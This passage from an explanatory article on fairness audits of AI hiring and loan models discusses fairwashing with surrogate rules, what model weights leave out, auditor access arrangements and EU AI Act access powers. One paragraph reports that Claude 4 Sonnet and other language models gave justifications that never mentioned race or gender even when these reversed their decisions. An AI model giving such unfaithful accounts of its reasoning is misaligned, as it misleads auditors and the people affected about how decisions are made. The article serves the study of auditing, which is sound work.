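|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Aged 60 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The average is $(0.3+0.9)/2=0.6$ at age 20 and $(0.5+0.7)/2=0.6$ at age 60. The plot is therefore flat and age appears not to matter, even though the model scores a 60-year-old who has just started a job 0.2 higher than a 20-year-old who has just started one. This difference is missing from the plot because the average includes a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, who can't exist. A company could deliberately produce a flat plot by adjusting how its model scores impossible applicants, without changing any real decisions.

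A surrogate model can also mislead by hiding a gap between groups, even when it matches most of the original model's decisions. Suppose a bank's model accepts 400 of 800 majority applicants (50 per cent) and 60 of 200 minority applicants (30 per cent). The bank then publishes a short list of rules as an explanation of its model, and the rules reproduce the model's decisions for 960 of the 1,000 applicants, or 96 per cent. If the other 40 are all minority applicants whom the model refused and the rules would accept, the rules accept 50 per cent of both groups and show no gap. Aïvodji and colleagues, whose 2019 paper Casper and colleagues cite, call this kind of misuse "fairwashing".

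In both cases an auditor who relies on a summary of the outputs can miss the problem, but ordinary queries are enough to find it. A pair test on a plausible new employee shows the effect of age, and counting the bank's actual decisions shows the 20-point gap. Calculating agreement separately by group would also show that the rules match only 80 per cent of decisions for the minority group.

A language model's account of its own reasoning is another explanation built from outputs. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when changing them reversed its decision. Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in the written justifications of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

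White-box explanations may do better because they can use gradients and the model's internal representations. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an unsolved problem.

### What the weights leave out

Even an auditor who understands a model completely may be unable to say whether it produces a gap. Take a model whose score is a weighted sum of features, with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$. The difference between two groups' average scores is

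$$\sum_j w_j\,(\mu_{A,j}-\mu_{B,j})$$

where $\mu_{A,j}$ is the average of feature $j$ among applicants from group A. The weights are inside the model, and the averages depend on who applies. Suppose each year in a job adds 0.02 to the score and each debt takes away 0.03. If men who apply to a bank have on average two more years in their jobs and one debt fewer than women, their average score is 0.07 higher. At another bank where men and women have the same averages, the same model produces no difference.

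An auditor also can't learn from the weights and gradients what threshold the bank uses or whether a loan officer can overrule the model. Pymetrics' auditors had its source code, but they could not have learned from it who would apply for each job.

For most group measures, an auditor who has the model's scores would therefore gain more from the employer's records than from the weights. Casper and colleagues include deployment details, training data and internal evaluations in what they call "outside-the-box" access. An internal evaluation might show that the company already knows about a problem with older applicants, so the auditor could concentrate on groups the company had not tested. A record of who labelled the training data can suggest where to look for bias if the labellers were unrepresentative. These are only leads because data and documents don't determine how the finished model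 behaves, as Cen and Alur point out.

### Arrangements short of handing over the model

Developers can give auditors more access than ordinary users get without letting them take away a copy of the model. The table compares four ways to do this. Casper and colleagues describe the second and third in most detail.

| Arrangement | What it adds to a fairness audit | Main concern for the developer |
|---|---|---|
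| Probabilities for approved auditors | Calibration, AUC gaps and the effect of other thresholds | Scores make a model easier to copy |
| Tests run on the developer's machines | Gradients, activations and trials of a repair | Some results reveal the weights |
| A secure room at the developer's offices | Any test the auditor chooses | Cost, and leaks by visiting staff |
| Training data and documents | Thresholds, known problems and who is in the data | Privacy and trade secrets |

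An auditor who can run tests on the developer's machines has what Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box access*. The auditor submits a program, the developer's computers run it on the model, and only the results come back. In a fairness search, one gradient request could replace all the queries that MAFT needs to estimate the gradient. Karvonen and Marks's edit could also be run this way. In one version, the auditor gets full access to a mock model with mock data, develops the tests there, then submits them to run on the real model and data. The auditor still has to trust that the developer ran them on the model its customers use.

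Keeping the weights on the developer's computers doesn't always keep them secret. The two-feature loan model from the section on estimated gradients shows why. Its score is $f=1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$, so its gradient is

$$\nabla f=f(1-f)\,w$$

The applicant with three years in her job and four debts scored 0.231, with a gradient of $(0.071, -0.107)$. Dividing the gradient by $0.231\times0.769$ gives 0.40 and $-0.60$, which are the model's two weights, so one gradient request reveals the whole model. Precise scores would reveal it after two well-chosen queries, or three if the model also has a constant term. A large network is much harder to copy because it has far more weights, but Casper and colleagues note that some combinations of internal values can allow reconstruction there too. They think that sharing a small subset of the weights would pose little risk. They suggest that developers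 should be able to object to particular requests and have someone else settle the dispute.

Auditors can work more flexibly in a secure room because they don't have to fit every test into an interface. Other industries accept the expense of this kind of access. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities in person. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts with non-disclosure clauses, and American law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors under similar rules may be less likely to leak secrets than a developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

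That argument is stronger against concerns about copying than against concerns about privacy. Training data and application records can contain personal information about people who never agreed to an audit. Cen and Alur list laws that limit access for these reasons. California's privacy law does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets in their risk assessments, and European data protection law requires measures to be necessary and proportionate. Casper and colleagues mention that companies also have a motive to refuse access because an audit may uncover failings that damage their reputation or lead to lawsuits.

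A regulator can reduce both risks by asking for less. To compare selection rates, it needs each applicant's group, decision and job, but not names or full CVs. If it also wants to test other thresholds, the next step is to give approved auditors the probabilities. Access to activations is worth the extra burden mainly when the auditor has to establish why a gap exists or rule out rare cases of unequal treatment.

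### What European authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the strongest access to public authorities. Under Article 74, the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act can get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate. They can see the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights, so it is unclear how far an authority could use it to examine a neural network, whose behaviour depends much more on its weights than on its code.

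The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended other parts of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office can now order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. It can also inspect premises and appoint independent auditors. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities normally remain responsible for a hiring tool that a vendor builds on another company's model, and for many systems run by banks.

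Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can request the documents they need, but only through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. A consumer group has no such right, but it can submit a complaint, and the authority then decides whether to investigate.

The amendments may also help companies that want to test their own systems. In exceptional cases, companies that provide or use AI systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. One condition is that no other party receives or sees the sensitive data. Read literally, this means a company relying on the exception could calculate an impact ratio by ethnicity but couldn't give an outside auditor the underlying records.

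Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules that classify systems as high-risk start on the same dates, so until then authorities have little basis to examine a hiring or loan model under Article 74.

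A hiring tool put on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the tool is intended for use by a public authority, the provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
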